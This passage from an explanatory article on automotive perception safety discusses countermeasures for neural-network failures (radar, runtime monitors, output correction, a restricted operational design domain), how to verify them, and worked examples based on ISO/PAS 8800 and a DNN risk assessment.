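| Borderline case | A second camera at another angle, combining images over time, acting on the more dangerous of two likely answers | Images taken moments apart may share the same ambiguity |
| Training gap | A monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs, a different type of sensor, a narrower operational design domain | The network may fail on inputs that the monitor accepts |
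| Incomplete class definition | A separate sensor or program that detects the missing state | Engineers must already know which state is missing |

Handing control back to the driver doesn't help if the driver is asleep. For the closed-eye scenario, a separate eyelid detector would be a better safeguard, combined with an alarm and a controlled stop if the driver doesn't respond.

#### Second sensors and monitors

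Attaoui and colleagues suggest adding radar if retraining can't fix the child-seat failures. Radar helps because it measures something different from the camera's picture. It can detect the small movements of breathing, which a bag doesn't make. A second camera beside the first would probably capture the same view of the bag and lead to the same mistake.

Sahu and Carlan recommend a runtime monitor, a program that checks inputs during operation and blocks those unlike the known data. They suggest measuring the remaining risk by the inputs that pass the monitor but still cause failures. Such a monitor may not detect a missing class. If the training set contained closed eyes with arbitrary gaze labels, a closed eye would resemble the known data.

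#### Correcting the output while the car drives

In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra tested a safeguard that leaves the perception networks unchanged. They collected 5,000 pairs of true states and perception outputs in a simulator, then trained a separate network to estimate which true states could have produced each output. The car acts on the most dangerous of these states. For example, if perception estimates that the vehicle ahead is 30 metres away but the true distance could be anywhere from 22 to 33 metres, the car behaves as if it were 22.

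The researchers combined three road shapes, six weather conditions and three controllers into 54 cruise-control scenarios. With uncorrected perception, the car left its lane or hit the vehicle ahead in 45 of them, all in bad weather. The correction prevented this in 33 of the 45. Those 33 drives took an average of 2.8% longer than with perfect perception, so the car did not avoid these failures just by crawling or stopping.

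In the other 12 scenarios, the true state sometimes lay outside the estimated range. Across the test data, the range contained the true state 91.2% of the time. The method can therefore compensate for errors like those in its training data, but it may have a training gap of its own. It also works better for errors in numerical outputs than for missing classes, since no range of gaze angles includes "closed".

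#### Narrowing the operational design domain

If a network is unreliable in heavy rain and engineers can't fix it soon, they can forbid the system from operating in heavy rain. Such a restriction can work without a correct diagnosis, as with the freeway restrictions after Waymo's construction-zone incidents. But the car has to detect when it's outside the permitted conditions. In the hands-off example from Abbaspour and colleagues, the perception system used to detect this is also the source of the hazard, so they require several different ways of sensing whether the car is in its permitted area.

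### Verifying the countermeasure

After adding a safeguard, engineers test it on the scenario that prompted it and check that it hasn't created new hazards. For the closed-eye scenario, they would need recordings of closures lasting at least a second, with drivers and lighting they had not used to develop the detector. They would also need to check how often blinks and narrow eyes set off the alarm.

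A perfect result on a small test is weak evidence. If the system catches every closure in n independent trials, engineers can be 95% confident that its true miss rate is below about 3/n. They would need 300 closures without a miss to support a rate below 1%. Three hundred closures by one driver would not be enough, because they aren't independent evidence about other drivers.

ISO 21448 also requires engineers to evaluate unknown scenarios, which no existing cluster represents. They can't list these in advance, so they rely on methods such as long drives in varied conditions and, after release, monitoring incidents in the field. They put any new failure they find through the same analysis.

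### Examples from practice

In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, Hawkins (2025) works through a safety argument for a network that detects traffic signs on UK roads. This illustrative example, written for the UK standards body BSI, shows how a risk for the whole vehicle becomes a target for a network.

The analysis starts with an acceptable number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. Engineers divide this by the number of stop signs a car would meet in that distance to get an acceptable probability of missing any one sign. The camera takes many images of each sign, so the engineers also decide how many correct detections the car needs and how far away it must start braking. In the example, the network must detect stop signs in 95% of images taken within 80 metres of the sign.

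That target doesn't account for how the failures are distributed. Suppose a car passes 20 stop signs and takes 60 images of each, 1,200 in total. The network can miss 60 images and still meet the target. The car has plenty of other chances to stop if the network misses three images of every sign, but it may drive straight past a snow-covered sign if all 60 misses are of that sign. Grouping the failures by sign and by cause would distinguish these cases.

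Hawkins also describes how engineers handle weaknesses in the data. The example uses about 52,000 images from German roads, so the engineers remove signs that don't exist in the UK. They check a random sample of labels and add synthetic images because too few real ones show heavy rain. They also merge several rare wildlife warnings into one class to balance the dataset. Merging the warnings deals with a training gap by changing the class definition, which is safe only if the car should respond to all those signs the same way.

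Even after development, the selected network meets its accuracy target only up to a certain level of haze. Under ISO/PAS 8800, its developers must report such limits to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle, who can then add another sensor or restrict driving in fog.

#### A risk assessment of network limitations

Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2025), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, applied the ISO 26262 ratings to camera perception in cars that drive themselves at least part of the time. They assessed five general limitations of neural networks and set a safety goal for each:

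- poor generalisation to new conditions;
- high demand for computing power, which can delay a response;
- decisions that people can't explain;
- implausible outputs, such as false obstacles; and
- sensitivity to small or malicious changes in the input.

They identified poor generalisation and sensitivity to input changes as key risks, and judged implausible outputs to have a relatively low impact on safety. They carried out a parallel security analysis because an attacker could exploit the same weaknesses, for example by placing an unfamiliar object in front of a car.

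Pavlitska and colleagues call the assignment of risk levels "inherently subjective". They based the ratings on their own judgement, without incident data or a wider panel of experts. For example, their controllability ratings use different assumptions about the driver. They rated implausible outputs C2 because a driver might regain control, but malicious inputs C3 because Level 4 cars don't rely on a driver as a fallback. Under the Level 4 assumption, implausible outputs would also be C3, which could raise their ASIL by one level.

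The assessment is also too general to replace the analysis of a particular network's failures. Its category of poor generalisation covers many training gaps, but the assessment has no separate category for borderline cases or incomplete class definitions. A team working on the gaze network would still have to find its closed-eye failures, estimate how often drivers fall asleep and decide how the car should respond.
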